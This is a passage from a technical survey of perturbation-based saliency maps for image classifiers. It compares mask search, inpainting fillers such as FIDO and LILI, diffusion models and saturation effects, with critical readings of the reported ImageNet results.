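where $\bar m$ is the mask before smoothing and $k$ is a bump that equals 1 at its center and falls off gradually. A pixel that was 1 stays 1, and its surroundings fade at a limited rate. In practice they use a softened maximum, which gives more pixels a useful gradient.

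Running the search at several areas also shows the order in which evidence matters. For a banjo, the 5% mask kept the fretboard, and for an elephant it kept a tusk. About 15% of a porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole photograph. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area increased, for areas below $a^*$.

The method's result still depends on the filler, the width of the smoothing bump and the score that counts as preserved, although Fong and colleagues say that the optimization has no tunable settings left. The reported $a^*$ may also be larger than the true minimum. An $a^*$ of 20% means that the search failed at 10%, so the minimum could be 11%, and a mask outside the smooth family could be smaller still.

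*Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) restricts the mask's shape even further. The mask is the inside of one smooth closed curve around a movable center, described by a handful of numbers instead of a grid. In one example, the curve settled on the same object from all nine starting positions. On 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, however, the 2019 masks scored better on a test of faithfulness (0.091 against 0.050) and placed slightly more of their weight inside the object's box (0.806 against 0.779). Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their curves fit elongated objects badly. The method would also draw a rounded outline whatever evidence the classifier used, so an outline around the object can look convincing without reflecting that evidence.

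### Down to single pixels

Smoothing the mask is a poor fit for medical images, where the evidence may be a tiny bleeding blood vessel. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) therefore optimize a separate mask value for every pixel and color channel. Instead of smoothing the mask, their method, FGVis, blocks adversarial patterns inside the network.

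The rule is that the altered image may activate a neuron only as far as the original image did. If $h_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ for the original image, and the neuron is a rectifier, its output for the altered image $e$ should satisfy

$$0 \le h_i(e) \le h_i(x)$$

Wagner and colleagues change only the backward pass. When a neuron's output exceeds the limit, they set the gradient through that neuron to zero, so this gradient cannot push the output further past the limit. If the neuron detects an edge or an object part, this makes the mask less likely to create an edge or part that was not already in the image.

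To test the rule, they started from a plain gray image and searched for a mask that would make the network output a class absent from the photograph. In one example, the photograph showed an agama lizard and the class was "limousine". Without the rule, the search succeeded for all 1000 photographs on each of four networks. With the rule, it succeeded for 0.2% of the photographs on VGG and none on the other three networks. The result is very clear for masks that add evidence, but less informative about the deletion objective, where the mask only has to weaken neurons, which the rule allows.

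FGVis had a deletion score of 0.0644 on ResNet-50, against 0.1076 for RISE (lower is better). Some of that lead is due to how FGVis makes its masks, by searching for pixels whose deletion lowers the class probability. A color experiment gives more independent support for the maps. The maps for school buses preserved mostly yellow, while those for minivans preserved edges and little color. When Wagner and colleagues swapped the color channels of the photographs, VGG still recognized 83.3% of the minivans but only 8.3% of the school buses, consistent with the maps.

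### A second network that outputs the mask

Searching separately for every image is slow, and Dabkowski and Gal argue that it also fits the mask too closely to that one image. They train a second network to produce the mask in a single pass. Its loss combines both objectives:

$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 \bar m - \log f(\Phi(x; m)) + \lambda_3 f(\Phi(x; 1 - m))^{\lambda_4}$$

From left to right, the terms penalize the mask's roughness and its average value $\bar m$, reward a high class probability when only the region remains, and penalize any class probability left after the region is removed. The same weights have to work for all 250,000 training images, so the network can't easily produce a new adversarial pattern for each one.

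At first, the network marked the main object whatever class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting a false class 30% of the time during training and penalizing any area the network then marked. They also varied the filler at random, using strong blur half the time and a random color with noise the other half. Otherwise the network could adapt to one filler, and any single filler can add evidence of its own. For instance, the classifier may treat a green patch as grass and raise the probability of "giraffe".

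The trained masking network processes more than 100 images per second. Its masks are sharp, and boxes drawn around them missed the object in 36.7% of ImageNet photographs, close to the 34.3% error of a VGG system trained on hand-drawn boxes. But this error rate measures how well the masks match the object, which may differ from the region the classifier used. The masking network contains a ResNet-50 already trained to recognize ImageNet objects, so it could outline a dog accurately even if the classifier under study used only the dog's nose. The penalty on mask area discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

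### Sufficient pixels in 2026

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to searching image by image with the preservation objective. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a mask that keeps a chosen output close to its original value:

$$\min_{m,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(\tilde x) - g(x) \rVert^2\right] + 2\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the output to preserve, such as the probability of one class, and $\alpha$ is a budget for the average mask value. The search adjusts $\alpha$ along with the mask. The altered image $\tilde x$ combines the kept pixels with heavy blur and a badly distorted copy of the same photograph. Random crops, rotations and color changes at every step make it hard for a mask to preserve $g$ through an adversarial pattern.

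On ten photographs, the masks that preserved the class probability kept an average of only 1.2% of the pixels for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, and 1.7% for a small vision transformer. However, the blurred surroundings also contribute to the prediction. The transformer gave the target class an average probability of 0.934 when the surroundings were blurred, but 0.682 when they were gray. For a photograph of a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.34. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the kept pixels as sufficient only in combination with whatever fills the rest of the image.

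They also kept the top 10% of pixels from each method's map and filled in the rest by interpolating between the pixels that remained. On a larger vision transformer, SEAMS retained an average class probability of 74.2%, compared with 23.7% for extremal perturbations. On a second transformer the figures were 76.3% and 26.2%. Their control experiments, on 100 photographs and two smaller networks, suggest that this gap has a lot to do with the interpolation:

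| Pixels kept (10% of the image) | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask made for this network | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| SEAMS mask made for the other network | 53.6% | 60.3% |
| Integrated gradients for this network | 47.1% | 28.3% |
| Randomly scattered pixels | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| A box in the center | 17.4% | 13.5% |

Scattered pixels do well because interpolation can rebuild much of the photograph from them, but little of the rest from a compact region. Extremal perturbations produce compact regions by design, so the test puts them at a disadvantage. SEAMS still beats random pixels on both networks, by a wide margin on ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small one on the transformer.

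Masks for the two networks had an average correlation of only 0.27, while masks from repeated runs on one network had a correlation of about 0.84. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on different evidence. The control results make that doubtful, since the transformer did slightly better with ConvNeXt's mask than with its own. Each network may be able to use either set of pixels. The high agreement between runs doesn't rule this out, because every run starts from the same uniform mask and only the random distortions differ.

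A SEAMS map takes about 40 seconds with the standard 2000 steps. In a test on 100 photographs, 50 steps took about 5 seconds and retained more of the class probability than 500 steps (79.6% against 73.1%). Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer of the pixels that the 10% test keeps.

### Better starting points for region search

One can also search without gradients by dividing the image into superpixels and adding them one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the class score most. This greedy search can't produce fine adversarial patterns, but an early choice can make it miss a better combination. Suppose region $a$ alone gives a probability of 0.5, and $b$ and $c$ give 0.2 each. Together $b$ and $c$ give 0.95, while $a$ with either of them gives 0.6. The greedy search picks $a$ first and so never finds the best pair.

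Gu and colleagues address this with TRACE, which compares whole sets of a fixed size. It draws random sets of regions, runs the classifier on each, and makes the regions in the best sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. The greedy search then starts from the best set found.

For ResNet-101 and 64 superpixels, this raised the insertion score slightly, from 0.8407 to 0.8478, and cut the number of classifier runs from about 4080 to 3730. The deletion score got slightly worse, going from 0.1301 to 0.1420. For a large transformer from the image-and-text model CLIP, the insertion score rose from 0.8431 to 0.8679. A better starting set helps to preserve the class, but deleting that set first doesn't necessarily remove the class any faster.

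### Why there can be several smallest regions

If a classifier can recognize a goldfinch from either its head or its wing, each region is sufficient, and the preservation objective does not favor either. The search returns the one it reaches first, which makes the other look irrelevant. In photographs with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS typically marks one or a few of them. The deletion objective avoids this problem, but when the prediction depends on two parts together, removing either part is enough to change it, so the map may show only one.

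In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet validation image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of VGG's original confidence. About 80% of the images had such a set with ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the area. For one goldfinch image, they show three different regions, each of which was enough for the network to predict "goldfinch" confidently.

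They report an average of about two non-overlapping sets per image, but their breakdown lists one set for 79% of images and two for 15%, which implies an average nearer 1.2. If two sets may share one patch, about 31% of images have more than one set. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a similar figure, about 30% across 5000 images. So many images, but not most, have a second sufficient region, at least at this coarse resolution.

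The number of sufficient regions also depends on the definition of "sufficient". *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) requires only that the classifier give the kept pixels the original label, and notes that its confidence in that label may be very low. A looser requirement allows smaller regions, and usually more of them.

No practical method can guarantee that it has found the smallest region, or all of them if there are several. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) proves that knowing one minimal region doesn't make it easier to decide whether another exists.

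Shitole and colleagues therefore show several regions at once, in a diagram that also gives the classifier's confidence after each patch is removed. They asked 100 people to predict which of two partly hidden versions of a photograph the classifier would score higher. People who saw the diagram answered correctly significantly more often than those who saw an ordinary saliency map.

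## Filling removed regions with a generative model

Gray squares and blur leave visible marks that the classifier can respond to. An inpainting model, a generative network trained to fill holes in images plausibly, replaces the removed region with content that looks like part of the photograph. It also comes closer to conditional sampling than the small Gaussian of Zintgraf and colleagues, because it can draw whole objects and uses much more of the scene. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) combined such a model with Fong and Vedaldi's region search. Its method is called FIDO because it fills in the pixels that a random mask drops out.

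### How FIDO finds a region

An inpainting model needs to know exactly which pixels are missing. The masks of Fong and Vedaldi don't provide this, because a pixel kept at 40% is neither present nor absent. FIDO instead gives each pixel a probability $\theta$ of being kept and draws masks of zeros and ones:

1. Set every keep-probability to 0.5. The probabilities form a 56 × 56 grid, which the method enlarges to the size of the image.
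2. Draw a batch of masks, deciding for each pixel separately whether it stays.
3. For each mask, give the remaining pixels to the inpainting model and paste its output into the gaps.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images and compute the log-odds of the target class.
5. Adjust the keep-probabilities by gradient descent, and return to step 2 until 300 batches are done.

The final keep-probabilities are the saliency map. One image takes about a minute on a graphics processor. With the preservation objective, the search minimizes

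$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathrm{Bern}(\theta)}\left[\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - s\bigl(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \hat x\bigr)\right]$$

where $m$ is a sampled mask, $\hat x$ the output of the inpainting model, $s$ the log-odds and $\lambda$ the price of keeping a pixel, usually 0.001. A small penalty on differences between neighboring probabilities keeps the map smooth.

Step 5 needs a trick, because a draw of zero or one has no useful gradient. A tiny change in $\theta$ nearly always leaves the draw as it was. FIDO computes gradients through a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution. With a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, it is

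$$\tilde m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. As the temperature $t$ approaches zero, $\tilde m$ becomes a draw that equals 1 with probability $\theta$. FIDO uses $t = 0.1$. At $\theta = 0.5$, about 89% of the values then lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so the approximation is close but the gradients are slightly biased.

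Unlike prediction difference analysis, FIDO uses only one filler for each mask.

### One very good score and one poor one

Chang and colleagues tested FIDO with two measures on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ResNet classifier. Both measures draw the smallest box around the pixels that the map marks. Localization error is the share of images in which this box overlaps too little with the hand-drawn box around the object. The Saliency Metric, which Dabkowski and Gal introduced, instead crops the image to the box, enlarges the crop and classifies it. If the box covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the crop's class probability is $p$, the score is

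$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

At a probability of 0.8, a crop covering a quarter of the image scores −1.16, while the whole image scores 0.22. Lower is better on both measures.

| Source of the box | Localization error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% | 1.029 |
| Fixed box in the center | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Masking network of Dabkowski and Gal | 47.8% | 0.076 |
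| FIDO with blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO with the average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO with an inpainting model | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Hand-drawn box | 0.0% | 0.392 |

FIDO with the inpainting model had the best Saliency Metric of any method, but a box in the center of every image located the object more often. Chang and colleagues explain that FIDO marks few pixels, including some around the object that matter to the classifier, so its maps need not match a large box drawn by a person. The bottom row of the table supports this explanation, because the hand-drawn boxes have a worse Saliency Metric than FIDO. A box can therefore hold the classifier's evidence without enclosing the object.

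FIDO's poor localization is also partly due to its threshold, which was fixed at 0.5, while the thresholds for Grad-CAM and the other gradient maps were tuned to minimize localization error. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tuned a threshold for every method in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, and FIDO's error was 27.9%. Their 2000 photographs were easier, since using the whole image as the box gave an error of only 39.7%, but FIDO beat that baseline by about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 in the earlier test.

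Both the sampled masks and the inpainting model contributed to FIDO's score. Chang and colleagues tested a version that replaced the sampled masks with Fong and Vedaldi's continuous mask, rounded to zeros and ones before each fill. On 1000 photographs, this version's Saliency Metric ranged from 0.535 to 1.426, depending on the rounding threshold, while FIDO scored −0.092. FIDO scored 0.763 with blur in place of the inpainting model.

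One FIDO map, for a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish, marks part of the net around the fish. The FIDO paper suggests that the net is evidence for the classifier. But the pixels that FIDO keeps also guide the inpainting model, so the search may have kept the net because it led to a more fish-like fill. These two effects cannot be separated using the map alone.

### How well each filler removes a bird

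Agarwal and Nguyen compared how completely several fillers remove an object. They took 1000 photographs of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation network, replaced it with a filler, and classified the resulting image with Inception-v3.

| What replaced the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Gray | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
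| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur is a poor way to remove an object such as a bird from an image. Even blurring the entire photograph left an average class probability of 0.32 across 2000 ImageNet images, and 0.93 in one printed example. No mask can satisfy the deletion objective on an image like that one if the removed region is filled with blur.

The ranking of the other fillers is harder to interpret. Noise ranked best, although it looks nothing like a real background, probably because it also disrupts the classifier's response to the pixels around the bird. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that a filler removed only the bird. Some of the 8.9% may also be correct guesses from the background, since a lake makes some birds more likely than others.

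Agarwal and Nguyen also give evidence that gray filler itself affects the classifier's output, beyond the effect of removing content. In a photograph of a freight car, covering part of the car with gray lowered its class probability from 0.83 to 0.39, while graying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. Across 1000 photographs, a gray patch entirely outside the object's bounding box changed the class probability by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch in the same place.

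### Inpainting inside three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether a better filler gives better maps by putting DeepFill-v1, the inpainting model that FIDO uses, into three existing methods. Two were LIME and the sliding patch of Zeiler and Fergus. The third, MP2, is Agarwal and Nguyen's simplification of Fong and Vedaldi's search. It drops the penalties and the jitter, starts with nothing removed, and removes two cells of a 28 × 28 grid at a time, choosing those with the largest gradients, until the class probability falls to 0.001.

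The table below gives localization error and two measures of how similar the maps stayed when a setting changed. Each cell lists the value with the usual filler, then with inpainting. Higher is better for the similarity measures.

| Method (setting that changed) | Localization error | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch (patch width) | 41.9% → 38.95% | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.40 → 0.32 |
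| LIME, 50 superpixels (random seed) | 28.05% → 26.55% | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| LIME, 150 superpixels (random seed) | not given | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.16 → 0.38 |
| MP2 (mask size) | 24.4% → 24.03% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.52 → 0.70 |

Inpainting reduced the localization error for all three methods, but for MP2 the difference was about seven photographs out of 2000. Fong and Vedaldi's original search had an error of 29.35%, so nearly all of MP2's improvement over it came from simplifying the search. Inpainting also improved the deletion scores for all three methods, which is somewhat stronger evidence because the scoring replaced pixels with gray and should have favored the gray-filled versions of the sliding patch and LIME.

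The clearest gain from inpainting was in LIME's stability. The classifier labeled about a fifth of the 100,000 gray-filled copies that LIME produced for 200 photographs as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). If most copies have a target-class probability near zero regardless of which regions are hidden, LIME's linear model has little to fit except noise. The labels of the inpainted copies were spread almost evenly. In one photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, the target-class probability stayed high in most inpainted copies but dropped when the dog's eye was missing, so LIME marked the eye each time it ran.

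Inpainting did not always help. Ordinary LIME was more stable than the inpainting version on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, and inpainting lowered the rank correlation of the sliding-patch maps. Agarwal and Nguyen show examples in which the inpainted copies kept a high class probability regardless of what the mask hid. This leaves LIME with almost no signal, as happens when gray copies all get a low probability.

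### Whether to keep the object or remove it

FIDO and MP2 use the same inpainting model but opposite objectives. Chang and colleagues tried both objectives and chose preservation because deletion produced more artifacts, especially with plain gray as the filler. They argue that it is much easier to lower the target class's probability by accident than to keep it high, because raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes will lower it. Adversarial examples rely on the same effect.

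Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion because preservation requires the inpainting model to generate surroundings for an object, whereas DeepFill-v1 was trained to fill a hole from its surroundings. In their test on 50 photographs of birds, the model filled the gap with realistic background when they removed the bird, but generated feathers and beaks when they removed the background. This can affect the map, because a generated beak can keep the class score high after the search has removed the real one.

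Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) take MP2's better results as confirmation that deletion suits inpainting. In the published version of their paper, MP2 with inpainting had a lower, and so better, Saliency Metric than FIDO (0.054 against 0.107) and a lower localization error. But MP2 with ordinary blur also beat FIDO on both measures (0.089 and 24.4%), so the advantage can't come mainly from deleting with an inpainting model. Chang and colleagues made the fairer comparison by changing only the objective, but they judged the results by eye on a few photographs.

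Both objections seem sound, but they apply to different masks. Deletion is prone to artifacts when the mask is fine enough to form adversarial patterns, which MP2's coarse grid makes less likely. Preservation fails when the kept region is so small that the inpainting model has to generate most of the image.

### Rose hips that grow back

When a deletion method fills the removed region by inpainting, the inpainting model may redraw the deleted object. Lindl and colleagues found this while developing LILI, a version of LIME that uses a newer inpainting model called LaMa. Part of LaMa works on the frequencies of the whole image, so even its early layers can use distant pixels. In the band-aid photograph on which eight plain-color fillers failed, LIME with DeepFill also failed to rank the band-aid first, and only LILI succeeded.

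In another photograph, the superpixels to be removed covered most of three rose hips but left a little of the fruit outside their borders. LaMa rebuilt the rose hips convincingly from what remained. When this happens, the classifier receives nearly the same photograph as before, so the saliency map assigns the removed region almost no importance.

LILI avoids this by enlarging the masks. Before drawing any samples, it traces the outline of each superpixel and adds to the mask every pixel in a small square around each point of the outline. For each perturbed copy, it then combines the enlarged masks of all the switched-off superpixels. With the enlarged mask, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background. In Lindl and colleagues' published examples, the classifier's confidence stayed high without enlargement and dropped sharply when they enlarged the masks by 8 pixels.

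The remedy makes the attributions somewhat less precise. Adding 8 pixels to each side of a square superpixel 40 pixels wide nearly doubles its area, from 1600 to 3136 pixels. The extra pixels belong to neighboring superpixels, which LIME's linear model still treats as visible, so LIME credits some of their effect to the enlarged superpixel.

An inpainting model may reconstruct a removed object even when it is working correctly. If the edges of three rose hips remain visible, the most likely content is three rose hips, so even perfect conditional sampling would give them a low saliency score.

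Clues to a removed object can remain even after its mask is enlarged by a few pixels. Shadows and reflections can lie well outside the mask, and *OSOR* (2026), which introduces a fast object-removal model, lists them as a main difficulty of the task. The shape of the hole is also a clue. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, often fill a hole with something that matches its outline and may redraw the removed object. Superpixels are vulnerable to this because they tend to follow object outlines.

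Yuan and colleagues started from a diffusion model and trained it to give similar results whether the mask was the original, an enlarged version, or a rectangle or random shape covering the original. On 300 test images with known correct backgrounds, a measure of visible error was 0.084 for their model and 0.104 for a standard inpainting version of the same starting model.

### LILI's image quality, stability and run time

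Lindl and colleagues compared LIME, LIME with DeepFill (called LIME-G) and LILI on ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v3 as the classifier.

| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality (Fréchet distance, lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency Metric, no mask enlargement (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| Saliency Metric, best enlargement | – | −1.744 (8 pixels) | −1.816 (3 pixels) |
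| Agreement between repeated runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Time per map | 4.4 s | about 9 s | about 12 s |

The Fréchet distance compares two sets of images by the activations they produce in Inception-v3's last pooling layer. It fits a Gaussian to each set and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are. Lindl and colleagues used 10,000 real photographs and five altered copies of each. Inception-v3 is also the classifier they explain, so the distance directly measures how much the altered images differ from real photographs in that classifier's activations. DeepFill's images had a larger distance than LIME's plain-color ones, so a generative filler doesn't guarantee images closer to real photographs. A low distance doesn't prove that anything was removed, because a model that restored every photograph perfectly would also score close to zero.

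LILI does modestly better than LIME on the Saliency Metric. Across 100 photographs, the best LILI setting beat LIME by 0.19 on average, while the middle half of LILI's scores spanned 1.07. The 8-pixel enlargement, which worked well in the printed examples, gave LILI a worse average (−1.692) than no enlargement.

The stability results seem to contradict Agarwal and Nguyen, who found that DeepFill made LIME more stable. However, they compared DeepFill with uniform gray and used half as many samples, while Lindl and colleagues used each superpixel's average color as the alternative, which disturbs the image less. The two groups also used different classifiers and measured agreement differently. Inpainting may therefore improve stability only when the alternative filler disturbs the image strongly. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting could reduce stability because an inpainted superpixel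 looks different depending on which others are missing, while a plain color stays the same in every copy, and because the enlarged masks overlap.

### Diffusion models

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared a diffusion model with four simpler fillers. The researchers removed more and more randomly chosen superpixels and recorded the probability of the original class. If that probability stays high, they count the filler as reliable, because the classifier can still use the remaining pixels. The diffusion model scored highest.

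This result is ambiguous by itself, because the probability would also stay high if the diffusion model rebuilt the object. The same researchers also ran a vision transformer with the missing tokens dropped, which rebuilds nothing, and its scores closely matched those with diffusion fillers. This suggests that reconstruction accounts for little of the diffusion model's score, at least for random removals.

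Blücher and colleagues found that the choice of filler changed the score more than anything else they varied, with a typical spread of 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the number of superpixels and 0.04 for their shape. Diffusion worked better with many small superpixels than with a few large ones, and it worked poorly with superpixels shaped like objects. They warn that realistic content always resembles some class, which biases the classifier toward whatever the model generated. Averaging over several fills would reduce the bias, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of fills.

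Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found other limits when they used Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, to test saliency maps. The model could not generate some of ImageNet's finer classes, so they left those out. It also handled scattered single pixels badly, so they removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead. When more than half of the image was missing, it often added a new object.

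### Seals, ice and boats

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied inpainting to the problem of counting harbor seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. Their network was YOLOv9, a detector that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score. They used Stable Diffusion to edit the 44 test images in which YOLOv9 found at least one seal with a confidence of 0.40 or more.

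Replacing the seals with ice or water eliminated all detections in 36 of the 44 images, but the detector still reported a seal in the other eight. The reported average confidence after removal, 0.108, must count the 36 images as zeros, so the remaining detections had an average confidence of about 0.59. In those eight images, either the detector responded to the surroundings or the fill still contained something like a seal, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

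They also pasted the original seals onto 15 invented backgrounds, including deserts and offices. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 composites. This is better evidence that the detector relies on the seals themselves than the removals were, because any working detector should stop finding seals once they are gone. It did worst on beaches, where it missed nearly a third of the seals.

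Replacing seals with boats was less successful. Stable Diffusion removed the seal without drawing a boat in 24 images and drew plausible boats in the other 20. The detector still reported a seal in 10 of those 20. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. But Stable Diffusion had to fit each boat inside a seal-shaped mask, so the boat's outline may have come from the mask, as Yuan and colleagues would predict.

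Small differences between fills also mattered. Of two edits that looked alike, one gave no detection and the other gave a detection with a confidence of 0.45. The cutoff was 0.40, so the difference in confidence may have been small, which a yes-or-no result doesn't show.

### A map of two networks

A map made with inpainting depends on the inpainting model as well as on the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 when a beak is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and the beak's score is the average drop in that probability when the beak is removed. One inpainting model, trained on many birds, redraws a missing beak nine times out of ten, so the average probability after removal is 0.82 and the beak scores 0.08. Another, trained only on landscapes, always draws sky, so the same beak in the same photograph scores 0.8, ten times as much.

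The explanation therefore depends partly on the second network's training data. Agarwal and Nguyen used versions of DeepFill trained on the same collections as their classifiers, whereas LaMa was trained on photographs of places and celebrities' faces. LaMa produced by far the most realistic images in the LILI experiments. But when Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried it on the seal photographs, they rejected it because its fills were often unrealistic or incomplete.

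Chang and colleagues acknowledge that FIDO can only be as good as its generative model, and they expected this limit to ease as such models improved. Better models produce fewer garbled fills, but they don't reduce reconstruction, because they can rebuild a removed object from fainter traces.

Repeating the work with a different inpainting model is one way to check for this dependence. Agarwal and Nguyen tried DeepFill's successor and found little change in their overall results, though the two models are closely related. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which studies how vision-language models describe scenes, used a stricter check. It remade all 1,306 edited scenes with a different type of model, and its main findings held. Averages can agree even when individual maps differ, so anyone relying on a single map should repeat the check for that image and look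 at the filled pictures, where a rebuilt rose hip is easy to see.

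## Why maps spread over objects or mark the background

A map can be hard to read even when the filler is realistic. The scores may cover a whole object evenly, follow its outline and leave the middle blank, or fall on the grass behind it. Each of these patterns can come from how a method computes and combines its scores. High scores on the background can also be correct, because the classifier may use it.

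### When any one part is enough

Gu and Tresp illustrate saturation with a classifier that outputs $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ for three binary features. For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1, and removing any one feature leaves it at 1. Prediction difference analysis therefore scores all three features 0, although the first two are the reason for the output.

They found the same effect in five ImageNet classifiers, using a photograph of two zebras. They cut out a head or one of two parts of the body and recorded the probability of "zebra":

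| Classifier | Whole photograph | Head removed | Part of body removed | Another part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

Each of the fifteen removals changed the probability by less than 0.01, and four raised it. Filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion. Inception-v3 and ResNet stayed saturated even when Gu and Tresp measured raw scores, so the softmax is not the only cause.

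*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) gives evidence of how common saturation is across 5000 ImageNet photographs. It uses the patch search of Shitole and colleagues to count the minimal sets of patches that are enough for a confident prediction. VGG and ResNet-50 had about seven such sets per image, with about seven of the 49 patches in each. Versions of ResNet-50 trained with more data augmentation had about ten sets of six patches. These sets often overlap, but removing a patch that belongs to only some of them leaves another set intact.

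In another photograph, prediction difference analysis marked the grass behind a tiger as evidence for "tiger". Gu and Tresp suggest saturation as the cause. Removing part of the tiger barely lowers the output, so even a small drop from removing grass stands out. Saturation explains the tiger's low scores, but not why removing the grass lowered the output at all.

Saturation also can't explain every poor map. In one photograph, the classifier divided its probability among several classes, including "wine bottle", "tray" and "Persian cat", so no class was saturated. Gu and Tresp still judged that the maps for those three classes marked the wrong pixels.

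### Showing one patch at a time

Their remedy, contextual prediction difference analysis, shows the classifier one patch and scores everything else. It cuts out a square patch, typically 20 pixels wide, enlarges it to the classifier's full input size and classifies it alone. It then moves five pixels along and repeats this across the image. Let $f(x)$ be the output for the whole image and $f(x_j)$ the output for patch $j$ alone. The difference between them is the contribution of the other patches, which share it equally. With $n$ patches, the score of patch $i$ is

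$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{f(x) - f(x_j)}{n-1}$$

In the example with the maximum, Gu and Tresp set absent features to 0. Each of the first two features alone gives an output of 1, and the third alone gives 0. The differences are 0, 0 and 1, so the features score ½, ½ and 0, as they should.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Rearranging it gives

$$r_i = \frac{f(x_i)}{n-1} + \text{a constant}$$

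so the map ranks patches by the classifier's output for each one alone. This works if one part is enough for the prediction, but not if the classifier needs several parts together. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the third feature is background that the classifier ignores, and all three features are 1. Any feature alone gives an output of 0, so every difference is 1 and all three features score 1. The background gets as much credit as the object.

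| Method | Scores for $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ at (1, 1, 0) | Scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Show one feature | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Shapley values, absent features set to 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |

Removing one feature at a time misses features when any one of them is enough for the classifier (an "or"), while features that count only in combination (an "and") are missed if each is shown alone. Shapley values handle both cases because they average a feature's effect over every combination of the other features, which is also why they need so many runs of the classifier.

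Real classifiers mix the two patterns. Shitole and colleagues describe a prediction as an "or" of several "ands", where any one of several groups of patches is enough, but only if all the patches in that group are present. The groups that Jiang and colleagues found in VGG and ResNet-50 cover about 7000 pixels, while a 20-by-20-pixel patch covers 400, so a patch that matters in combination may give a low output alone. Enlarging the patch about elevenfold also changes what it looks like. Gu and Tresp say the method works best for classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and position, and is unsuitable for networks trained on centered digits.

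Networks differ in how much they depend on every patch in a sufficient set. Jiang and colleagues removed patches from each sufficient set and counted the smaller sets that still kept half of the original confidence. They found about 300 per image for ResNet-50 and 5360 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Part of the difference comes from normalization, the step that rescales activations between layers. When they replaced layer normalization with batch normalization in a version of ConvNeXt with smaller filters, the count fell from 3090 to 673. A saliency method that works well on one architecture may therefore do worse on another.

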